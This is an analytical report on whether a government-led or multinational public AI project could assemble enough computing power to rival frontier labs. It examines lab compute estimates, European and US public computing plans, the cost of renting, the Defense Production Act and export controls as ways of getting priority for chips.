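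Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026). In the third quarter, its capital spending was 121% of the cash from its operations. It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of debt, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). By then it had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. The four hyperscalers' combined 12-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year.

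This doesn't mean that the hyperscalers are in distress. Amazon's operating cash flow grew by 29% to $168.3 billion, and its operating profit margin was the highest in its history. It has a deficit because it chose to spend more on building than it earned, and it could return to surplus by building less. Goldman Sachs estimates that the five largest American companies will need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue in the coming years to break even on their spending.

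The frontier labs are more exposed, and trouble at a lab would hurt its backers. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Alphabet reported a quarterly profit of $112 billion in July, but 69% of it was unrealised gains on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). If the labs' valuations fell sharply, those gains would reverse, and a lab that could not raise money might default on its compute contracts.

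A government with cash could then buy or rent data centres cheaply, perhaps with trained staff still in place, and keep training while private labs cut back. This is probably the most plausible way for a project with a budget of tens of billions to come close to the private frontier. But it would have done so because investors stopped paying for frontier training on their own, rather than because it outcompeted the labs.

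If the AI market crashed, a public project would have to compete with other companies for any data centres that came up for sale or rent, much as Anthropic rented one from xAI this year. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft make large profits outside frontier AI and would not have to sell their best data centres. A crash would also reduce tax revenue just when the government needed money, and voters might wonder why it was investing in something that private investors had abandoned. For a project led by middle powers, most of the cheap capacity would be in the United States and subject to American law.

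Companies would also keep the compute they already have if spending slowed. Epoch AI points out that the total stock of compute could keep growing for years even if capital spending stayed flat, and companies could keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

Juijn and colleagues argue that if a European project failed to produce competitive models, it could recover most of its investment in infrastructure by renting its chips to companies and academics short of compute. This fallback depends on chips being scarce. If demand crashed, a project that had bought early would own expensive equipment that few people wanted to rent.

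### Keeping the money coming

Governments have often found it hard to pay for large projects over many years. The US Congress votes on most spending annually, and in 1993 it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after about $2 billion had gone into it. By then the estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to over $10 billion, and most of the foreign money the government hoped for had not arrived. Congress later withheld nearly all of the American contribution to ITER for 2008. ITER continued because its other members kept paying, which is one advantage of a joint project over a national one. The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time, which makes a project's funding more secure but harder to increase when rivals speed up.

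Members of a joint project also argue about who gets the benefits. The ITER countries were deadlocked for well over a year over whether to build it in France or Japan. Juijn and colleagues expect similar pressure to spread an AI project's data centres across all participating countries. They say this would be unacceptably inefficient because chips in a large training run have to exchange data at high speed. They recommend between one and five sites. With around 30 member states, most would therefore pay for data centres in other countries.

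Cost overruns would be especially damaging to a public AI project racing private labs. In 2024 the organisation behind the ITER fusion experiment postponed the start of research operations to 2034 and estimated the extra cost at €5 billion. The experiment can survive that delay because no competitor is about to make it obsolete. If an AI project had a fixed budget and its chips and buildings cost 50% more than planned, it would get a third less compute.

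If approval is delayed, a budget that was once competitive can become too small. In 2024, Juijn and colleagues designed a project to be competitive with the leading companies by 2026. Its budget of roughly $12 billion a year would have been about three quarters of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, but it is about a quarter of what OpenAI expects to spend in 2026.

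## How much computing power could a public project assemble, and how soon?

If governments build everything they have announced, new public machines in Europe and the United States may have as much compute by mid-2028 as OpenAI used at the end of 2025, perhaps twice as much. OpenAI expects its data centres to have at least five times their 2025 electrical capacity by then. A joint project could move faster by renting chips. A US-led project could get far more compute by taking over what private companies already own, but it would then be using state power against its rivals rather than building more than they do.

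### What the labs have

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the computing power of the five labs that have the most, each with a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|
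| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install, and Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million were running. That puts the five labs' share of running capacity between 38% and 51%.

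OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its electrical capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into chips by making assumptions about which Nvidia models OpenAI was renting, and got a broadly similar answer from OpenAI's reported cloud bill. On this estimate, OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold in two years. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but outsiders can only guess how much goes to their AI labs rather than to other internal uses or, in Google's case, cloud customers. Google DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

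The H100-equivalent is also a rough unit. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that it measures only a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a fast and fairly imprecise kind of calculation. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as 2.3 H100s on this measure, which ignores how memory and connections to other chips affect performance in practice.

The labs have clearly kept growing, though there are no estimates yet for the end of 2026. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by then, which Epoch AI took to mean another fourfold increase in compute. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that OpenAI's spending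 has been growing threefold a year. Chip supply has also grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, equal to 2 million H100s, which is more than OpenAI's total stock at the end of 2025.

A public project might not need to match these totals, because labs use part of their compute to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. A project without customers could therefore do as much research as OpenAI did in 2025 with about half of OpenAI's chips, or as much as Anthropic with about two thirds of Anthropic's.

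### The European Future AI Initiative

On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris, together with the European Commission. It is the closest thing yet to a middle-power project. *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the French presidency's press release, describes an open, non-profit research lab starting with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of seed money over five years. They include the chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. The member countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers for five years. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

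The Commission has promised to speed up approval of the lab's legal form, a type of consortium that lets EU states run digital infrastructure together. The expected start is the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

100 million GPU-hours is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously for a year. If they were H100s, EFAI would have about 1/150 of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If they were as fast as Google's seventh-generation TPU, it would have about 1/66. The allocation is still large by the standards of public science. JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 speed, so EFAI would need about half of such a machine. Europe's public machines already have other users.

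The lab could put all 100 million hours into one training run instead of spreading them over the year. On H100s working at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the run would use about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or up to twice that with 8-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit figure is about seven times the compute used to train GPT-4 but only a third of what Berg and Ho give for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The lab would then have no hours left that year for experiments, which use most of the research compute at private labs.

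Instead of trying to win by size, though, EFAI promises in its press release to work "beyond large language models", on projects too slow for venture capital and too demanding for universities. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French press report, gives models of the physical world as an example. If the lab found a design that needed far less compute, its small allocation would matter much less. But it plans to practise open science, so private labs could adopt the design and run it on a hundred times as many chips.

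### Gigafactories and national machines

The EU's larger plan is to build "gigafactories", data centres for training frontier models. In July 2026 the European Commission opened bidding for up to seven of them. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, making it about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running in the EU, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). The EU and its member states would pay about €10 billion and private investors about €20 billion, but the scheme opened with only about €1 billion committed. The Commission wants the sites working by mid-2028, according to *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (Euronews, 2026).

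Seven sites would have 700,000 chips. How much compute that is depends on the chips:

| If each chip equals | Seven gigafactories | Share of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | 0.7 million H100e | 40% |
| 2.3 H100s | 1.6 million H100e | 92% |
| 5 H100s | 3.5 million H100e | 200% |

The last row is a guess at how powerful chips bought in 2027 or 2028 might be. Even with those chips, all seven sites together would have slightly less computing power than one private data centre, Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, which Epoch AI projects will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028.

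At the price of the data centres that other companies are equipping for Anthropic, €30 billion would buy about three quarters of a gigawatt, less than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors in those data centres committed $34.5 billion for a little over a gigawatt of TPUs and $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of buildings, or about $45 billion per gigawatt for both.

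A joint project might get only part of this capacity, because private investors are to provide two thirds of the money and will want paying customers. If governments received chips in proportion to their contribution, they would have about 230,000, spread over as many as seven sites.

Europe's ordinary public supercomputers are much smaller. The contract for LUMI-AI, a new machine in Finland, is worth €387.8 million (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). At their third-quarter rate, the four hyperscalers spend more than that on capital projects in about five hours. In November, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) placed JUPITER among the world's ten most powerful systems, with a second machine of its class, Alice Recoque, to follow in 2027. But that ranking,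 the TOP500, tests the high-precision arithmetic used in traditional science, and most companies don't enter their AI data centres.

The largest public computing plans in the United States are part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to combine the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data with AI. A month earlier, the department had announced two supercomputers for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Equinox with 10,000. A Blackwell chip can do a little more than twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the two machines would come to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a seventh of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. Their main purpose is scientific research, so a project to build general-purpose AI would have to compete with physicists and chemists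 for time on them.

Governments once owned many of the leading machines but have fallen far behind. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by Epoch AI, found that companies controlled 80% of the computing power in AI supercomputers, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*. Governments and universities therefore had at most 20%. More recent data don't separate out the public share, but they show ownership becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

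### What pooling American compute would do

Berg and Ho made the most ambitious estimate for a public project. In July 2025, they used two methods to conclude that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That would be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run and about 500 times the size of the largest run then known.

One starts from money. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of American output as Apollo at its peak, and 80% of that goes on hardware. A dollar spent on an H100 buys about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second, and each year's dollar buys 30% more than the last. The chips then work on a single model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their peak speed. Eight-bit arithmetic doubles the result:

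0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The other estimate starts from the chips that companies would buy anyway. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion, after allowing for wear. They estimated further purchases of about $230 billion a year from the American share of Nvidia's projected sales. Together, this hardware would equal 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The headline figure lies between the results of the two estimates. Such a cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, and they judged that chips would run short before electricity did.

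Both routes assume that private compute ends up in the project. The second does so explicitly, since it counts nearly every AI chip in the country. The first seems to need only money, but that much government spending on top of private demand would drive up prices, an effect Berg and Ho set aside.

If the project had to leave most of the 27 million chips to other buyers and got only a fifth of them, it could do a training run of about 6 × 10^28 FLOP in the same 100 days. That is still nearly 3,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, but any private lab with another fifth could do the same.

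Pooling existing compute would improve a public project's position relative to its rivals far more than buying compute would. Berg and Ho estimated that combining existing American compute in one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much as it would otherwise have, and bring progress forward by about a year. The gain looks similar in Epoch AI's newer figures, in which the five labs' combined compute at the end of 2025 was 3.5 times OpenAI's. But a project that gained its lead this way would have absorbed its American rivals, so it would compete only with labs abroad.

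The estimate's end date has also slipped, because it allowed three years of purchases ending in 2027 and nobody has started such a project. The same three years would now run to the end of 2029. By then, private training runs would be close to 3 × 10^29 FLOP without any government project, if they followed the trend of fourfold yearly growth that Berg and Ho use for comparison. A project starting today would get more compute per dollar, but much of the two-year acceleration Berg and Ho described is gone.

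A project also could not jump straight to a run 500 times larger than any before it. Developers test their methods on runs of increasing size, and each test takes time no matter how many chips they own. Berg and Ho suggest this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and effort than expected.

### Renting what the labs don't use

At the end of 2025, between 6 and 10 million H100-equivalents were running outside the five labs, several times what OpenAI had. A joint project that rented a tenth of that outside compute would have more than the Genesis Mission's two machines provide, and would not have to wait for construction.

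Anthropic has shown how quickly a developer can add compute by renting it. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, 26 times as much compute as EFAI would have with H100s. According to 龙, in *IPO前的军备竞赛*, the deal runs until May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but either side can cancel at 90 days' notice. A public project that rented on those terms might lose its compute during a training run.

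Most of the compute outside the labs is also in use. Companies use it to choose which advertisements and posts to show people, run open-weight models, generate images and do research in biology and robotics. The project would have to outbid both these companies and the labs. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for data centres as small as 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest sites were running late, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

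The labs' own spending gives a rough idea of the cost. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its computing capacity grew from about 390,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, OpenAI paid roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent for the year. Anthropic's deal with xAI costs up to $15 billion a year, or at most $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent in Colossus 1. The true price per H100-equivalent is lower because the deal also covers part of a second data centre, but Epoch AI suspects Anthropic is paying a large premium.

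At these two prices, a million H100-equivalents would cost between $18 billion and $50 billion a year. The whole yearly budget of the European plan by Juijn and colleagues, about $12 billion, would be enough to rent between 240,000 and 670,000. That could support a respectable lab, but it is a small fraction of the about 7 million that OpenAI probably has now.

The opportunity to rent compute may not last. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Anthropic has signed agreements since October 2025 for at least 14.8 gigawatts, 龙 reports, and OpenAI plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. Not all of that will get built, and a lab that overcommitted might have capacity to sublet.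 But if a public project waits until 2029 to rent, the labs may already have reserved most of the compute it wants.

### A moving target

A project that builds its own data centre has to aim at where its rivals will be when it opens. Suppose it orders exactly as much compute as the leading lab has on the day of the decision. By opening day the lab will have multiplied its own compute by:

| Time to build | Rival grows 2.5-fold a year | Rival grows threefold a year | Rival grows fourfold a year |
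|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 years | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 years | 16 | 27 | 64 |

If OpenAI's compute keeps growing at its 2024 and 2025 pace, a site that is planned to match OpenAI's compute today and takes two years to build will open with a sixteenth of what OpenAI has by then. The project would have to order 16 times OpenAI's current compute to open level with it, and 48 times to open with a threefold advantage.

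A 48-fold increase from 7 million H100-equivalents would bring the total to about 340 million. That is roughly all the AI compute the world would have at the end of 2028 if new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI finds it has since 2024. No budget could buy that much in an open market, because it would leave nothing for OpenAI or anyone else.

Sixteenfold growth may be too much to expect, however. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's data centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. Capacity would therefore triple from 2026 to 2028, and since newer chips do more with each watt, Anthropic's compute might grow five- or sixfold. If OpenAI's also grew sixfold, a public project would need about 126 million H100-equivalents for a threefold advantage at the end of 2028. That is still more than a third of the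 projected world total.

The computing power of the largest single sites has grown about as fast as that of the labs. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and the record for the largest AI data centre has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch projected that the largest sites would pass one million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2026. Doubling every seven months means growing about elevenfold in two years, which is roughly the time the Commission has allowed between opening the bidding for its gigafactories and switching them on.

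Governments could shorten the wait. xAI built the first stage of Colossus in just over four months, although Berg and Ho note that people in the industry usually consider 16 months very impressive for such a project. Anthropic avoided relying on a single builder by partnering with the cloud company Fluidstack, which leases from five separate projects. Construction can therefore go on at several sites at once, and the developers contribute land, permits and access to power.

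A joint project could pay for its chips much as Anthropic did. In that deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from each TPU sold, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest guaranteed part of the loan costs 5.75% a year, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee costs 8.5%, partly because those lenders are repaid last. A government could provide a similar guarantee for a joint project, and the members would need little cash at the start. They would still owe rent for five years, even though newer chips would soon outperform the ones they were leasing.

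Buying the chips last would also help. They make up about three quarters of the cost of a data centre, based on Anthropic's figures. A project that secured its sites and buildings first could choose its chips a few months before opening and get the newest generation. It would still have to buy more every year to avoid falling behind.

Even under generous assumptions, the compute now planned in Europe would leave a middle-power project well behind OpenAI. If the project had all seven gigafactories to itself in mid-2028, and each chip were equal to five H100s, it would have 3.5 million H100-equivalents. That is about what OpenAI had in mid-2026, assuming OpenAI's compute has quadrupled this year. The project would therefore start two years behind in compute, and the gap would widen unless its members kept buying chips as fast as OpenAI does.

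## Could governments put a public project first in the queue for AI chips?

The United States could probably use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put a joint project ahead of private labs in the queue for Nvidia's chips. A project run by middle powers would have no such authority over the companies that design AI chips, so it would have to order early or use the machines and memory that chipmakers buy from its members as leverage. Either way, other buyers would get fewer chips for a year or two, because the factories can't keep up with existing orders.

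### How a chip reaches a customer

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips for sale, while Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, using lithography machines that only ASML makes. TSMC names each generation of its manufacturing process after a length, most recently 3 and 2 nanometres. A wafer spends several months in the factory.

The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Other companies then build the packaged chips into servers and ship them to data centres.

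All of these main components are scarce. Wafers at 3 and 2 nanometres and CoWoS packaging were still in short supply in September, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026). Chen's *AI hands foundries pricing power* (2026) forecasts a prolonged shortage of both CoWoS and HBM. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that tight packaging supply was limiting his customers' growth. Yicai reported that by October, Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders.

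TSMC is expanding fast, with nearly 25 building projects under way (张, *台积电法说会*). But its second Arizona factory won't start volume production until the third quarter of 2027, and a newly announced 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan will follow in the first half of 2028. Packaging capacity can grow sooner because the equipment takes only seven to nine months to arrive. Market rumours reported in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) put 2027 output at 200,000 wafers a month or more.

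### How suppliers choose between customers

TSMC is reportedly considering a 20% price rise for packaging (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*), but Wei has ruled out the sudden four- or fivefold increases that would put customers out of business. TSMC therefore has to ration its supply rather than simply sell to the highest bidder. It asks its customers, and the cloud companies that buy from them, how much they will need, and assumes the total is too high because every customer is optimistic. It also checks on the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings and server racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage. A public project that hadn't yet agreed on where to build would do badly on this check.

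The order of the queue changes over time. Nvidia and Apple still take the most advanced capacity, but Amazon recently gained more 3-nanometre supply after it sent more chip designs into production. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall.

A project that wanted finished chips would queue at Nvidia rather than at TSMC. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to October. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of that, and smaller cloud companies, industry and other buyers bought the remaining $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's filing, gives these figures. So a buyer doesn't have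 to be a hyperscaler to get chips. The European plan by Juijn and colleagues sets aside €13 billion for chips, about 13 days of Nvidia's data-centre sales. A project that small could probably buy like any other customer, but priority matters much more for a project that wants a large part of the world's output.

### Ordering years ahead

Any government or company can sign a long-term purchase commitment, and the contract can cover factories in Taiwan and South Korea as easily as anywhere else. Nvidia already does this, and its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. Including its promises to customers, the total is $540 billion, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A newcomer would be seeking capacity in a supply chain where Nvidia has already committed to large purchases.

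Forethought suggests that governments commit to buying a very large number of chips at a future date, which would reduce the risk to Nvidia and TSMC of expanding. This is the only one of the four tools that could increase supply rather than move chips from one buyer to another. It is slow, because a new factory takes years to build. The commitment also has to be believable, which is harder for a US agency that depends on yearly votes in Congress than for Nvidia.

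Private companies have placed most of the big advance orders for AI chips, though some states have tried to place them too. In 2025, Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced plans to buy hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. It needed American export licences to receive them, so money and a signed contract did not guarantee delivery.

### Rated orders in the United States

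The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies accept contracts that promote the national defence and fill them before other orders. These orders are rated either DO or DX. Suppliers must fill DO-rated orders before unrated ones, and DX-rated orders before all others. The Pentagon gives a DO rating to roughly 300,000 orders a year and keeps DX for a short list of urgent programmes, such as nuclear missiles. Suppliers must pass the rating on to their own suppliers and can't charge more than they would for a similar unrated order. A DO rating would usually be enough for AI chips, since nearly all the competing buyers are commercial.

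Only the US government can issue these ratings, and it would have to treat the joint project as part of the national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly, including some kinds of aid to foreign countries and, according to Farber's *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026), renewable energy. In *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), the libertarian Cato Institute complains that presidents of both parties now use the Act as a general tool of economic intervention. President Trump invoked it for munitions and supply chains in June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. In October the US Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026),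 but that money comes from the Act's funding powers and gives the refineries no priority in a queue.

The Act can't compel TSMC's factories in Taiwan or SK Hynix's in South Korea, but it may not need to, because Nvidia decides who receives the chips that TSMC makes for it. A rated order to Nvidia would send some of those chips to the project, though the order would not make TSMC produce more chips for Nvidia. Companies can also refuse a rated order for something they don't normally supply, so Google and Amazon might be able to refuse orders for the chips they make only for their own data centres.

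The United States mostly has to ask for priority outside its own territory. The Pentagon has non-binding agreements under which allies, including South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, encourage their companies to put American defence orders first. Taiwan has not been on the published list of countries with these agreements. When carmakers ran out of chips in early 2021, Germany, Japan and the United States asked Taiwan's government for help. Without a legal order, TSMC agreed to put carmakers first for any extra capacity and planned to make 60% more of one important type of car chip that year.

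The best recent test of rated orders is the American vaccine programme. In 2020 the government put priority ratings on contracts with most of the companies it was funding, so those companies received filters, sterile bags and filling capacity before other buyers. Pfizer, which had not taken federal money to develop its vaccine, got similar help after a new purchase contract in December. In February 2021 the White House gave it priority for pumps and filtration equipment that were holding up production. Berg and Ho note that officials invoked the Defense Production Act over 100 times during the pandemic, and that the Manhattan Project used a similar power, the AAA rating. However, the vaccine programme depended heavily on suppliers with factories in the United States, whereas AI chip production does not.

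Nobody has publicly reported a rated order for chips to train a frontier model. Most writing on the subject concerns the president's broader power under the Act to control the general distribution of a material. The president can use this power only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to the national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a US project might use it to take so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would amount to a ban. A literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

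### Crisis orders in the European Union

The EU Chips Act of 2023 contains a much weaker version of the same power. The member states' governments must first declare a semiconductor crisis, on a proposal from the European Commission and for up to a year at a time. The Commission can then, as a last resort, order chip factories to put particular customers first. This applies mainly to factories that accepted the obligation in return for a special legal status or public support. The customers must work in critical sectors such as health, energy, transport or defence, or supply those sectors.

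A shortage of chips for training AI would be hard to fit into this definition. Public administration and digital infrastructure count as critical sectors, so the Commission's lawyers could try, but they would have to show that the shortage was preventing essential services from working, not just that a public project was months behind OpenAI.

Even a successful order would not secure leading AI processors, because the Act applies inside the EU and no factory there makes them. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden will make chips for cars and industry. The EU has not used the power for AI chips, and it did not declare a crisis in autumn 2025, when a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia left carmakers short of basic parts. In a crisis, the Commission could also buy chips on behalf of several governments, which might get them better terms, but it would still need a willing seller.

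### Denying chips to others

Export rules are the only legal tool here that applies directly to factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The United States claims control over foreign-made chips if American technology helped to make them, which covers practically all advanced chips. On that basis, in 2020 it stopped TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, which had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue the year before. In December 2024 it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in South Korea.

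These rules let governments block a sale but not decide who buys the chips instead. TSMC sold Huawei's former capacity to its other customers. secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter includes no sales of data-centre processors to China, so further restrictions there would free up few chips. The chips that China might have bought now go largely to hyperscalers. A public project would gain from a blocked sale only if it also had an order in place and a site ready.

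Congress came close to putting a queue for AI chips into export law. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the annual defence bill. It would have made chipmakers offer scarce AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress dropped it in December. In January 2026, a new licensing rule allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China provided American customers had enough supply, and capped those sales at half the volume sold in the United States. Both measures favoured American buyers as a group, so they would help a US-led project compete with foreign labs, but not with OpenAI or Anthropic. A similar rule covering all exports would seriously threaten a middle-power project.

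### What half of the new chips would buy

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute grows from 100 units to 300 in a year. A joint project that started with nothing and received half of the new chips would end the year with 100 units, a third of the total. Everyone else's combined stock would double to 200 units instead of tripling.

| Project's share of new chips | Its share of all compute after a year | Growth of everyone else's stock |
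|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2.8-fold |
| 25% | 17% | 2.5-fold |
| 50% | 33% | 2-fold |

This assumes that nobody retires old chips and that the project's order does not lead to extra production. Retirements change little, since the project's share would only rise from 33% to 34% if 10 of the original units wore out. Extra production matters more. If the project had ordered early enough for the factories to make 100 additional units, it would have the same 100 units, but out of 400, or a quarter of the total. Everyone else's stock would still triple, so the project would not have slowed any rival down.

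The project's lead over a particular lab depends on which buyers end up with fewer chips. Suppose the leading lab starts the year with 15 units and doubles them to 30, like everyone else. The project then has 3.3 times as much compute as the lab. Under the formula for compute leads, that is a lead of about 10 months if the lab goes back to quadrupling every year. But the lab could outbid other buyers for the remaining chips and reach 60 units, the same as if the project didn't exist. The project's lead would then shrink to about four months, and everyone apart from the project and the lab would get 55 new units, compared with 155 without the project.

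Priority on these terms would therefore hurt hospitals, universities and small companies more than the labs the project was supposed to overtake. To prevent that, the government would have to limit what the labs could buy as well as what the project received.

It would also cost a great deal, because a rated order comes with no discount. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia sells about $430 billion of data-centre products a year. Half of that is $215 billion, or 0.7% of US output, and chips from Google, Amazon and AMD would add to the cost. The project would have to repeat the purchase the next year to keep its share. If it received half of the new chips only once, and none while the world's stock tripled again, its share would fall from a third to a ninth.

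### Which countries have leverage

A US-led project would have most of the chip designers, and one of the three big memory makers, under its members' laws. Forethought wants four other countries from the chip supply chain among the founders, partly to put the project first in line for advanced chips and Nvidia first in line at TSMC. The members might even agree to sell sufficiently advanced chips to nobody else. This arrangement has a gap because Forethought leaves Taiwan, where TSMC is based, out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

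TSMC is moving some production to Arizona, where it has promised to invest $265 billion and where a rated order would apply to it directly. But it is also building 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years. Berg and Ho point out that a conflict over Taiwan could both prompt a crash project and cut off its chips. TSMC is also hard to pressure. It became more open about its bargaining power in October, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026). It is discussing a partnership with Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, but insists on running any plant itself.

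The members of a middle-power project don't design the leading chips, but they make things that Nvidia needs. The Netherlands has ASML, and German companies make the mirrors and lasers for its lithography machines. If South Korea joined, the project would also have SK Hynix and Samsung. Forethought lists threats that such countries could make to get a say in an American project, including withholding lithography machines and selling to China instead. They could also buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in a joint project.

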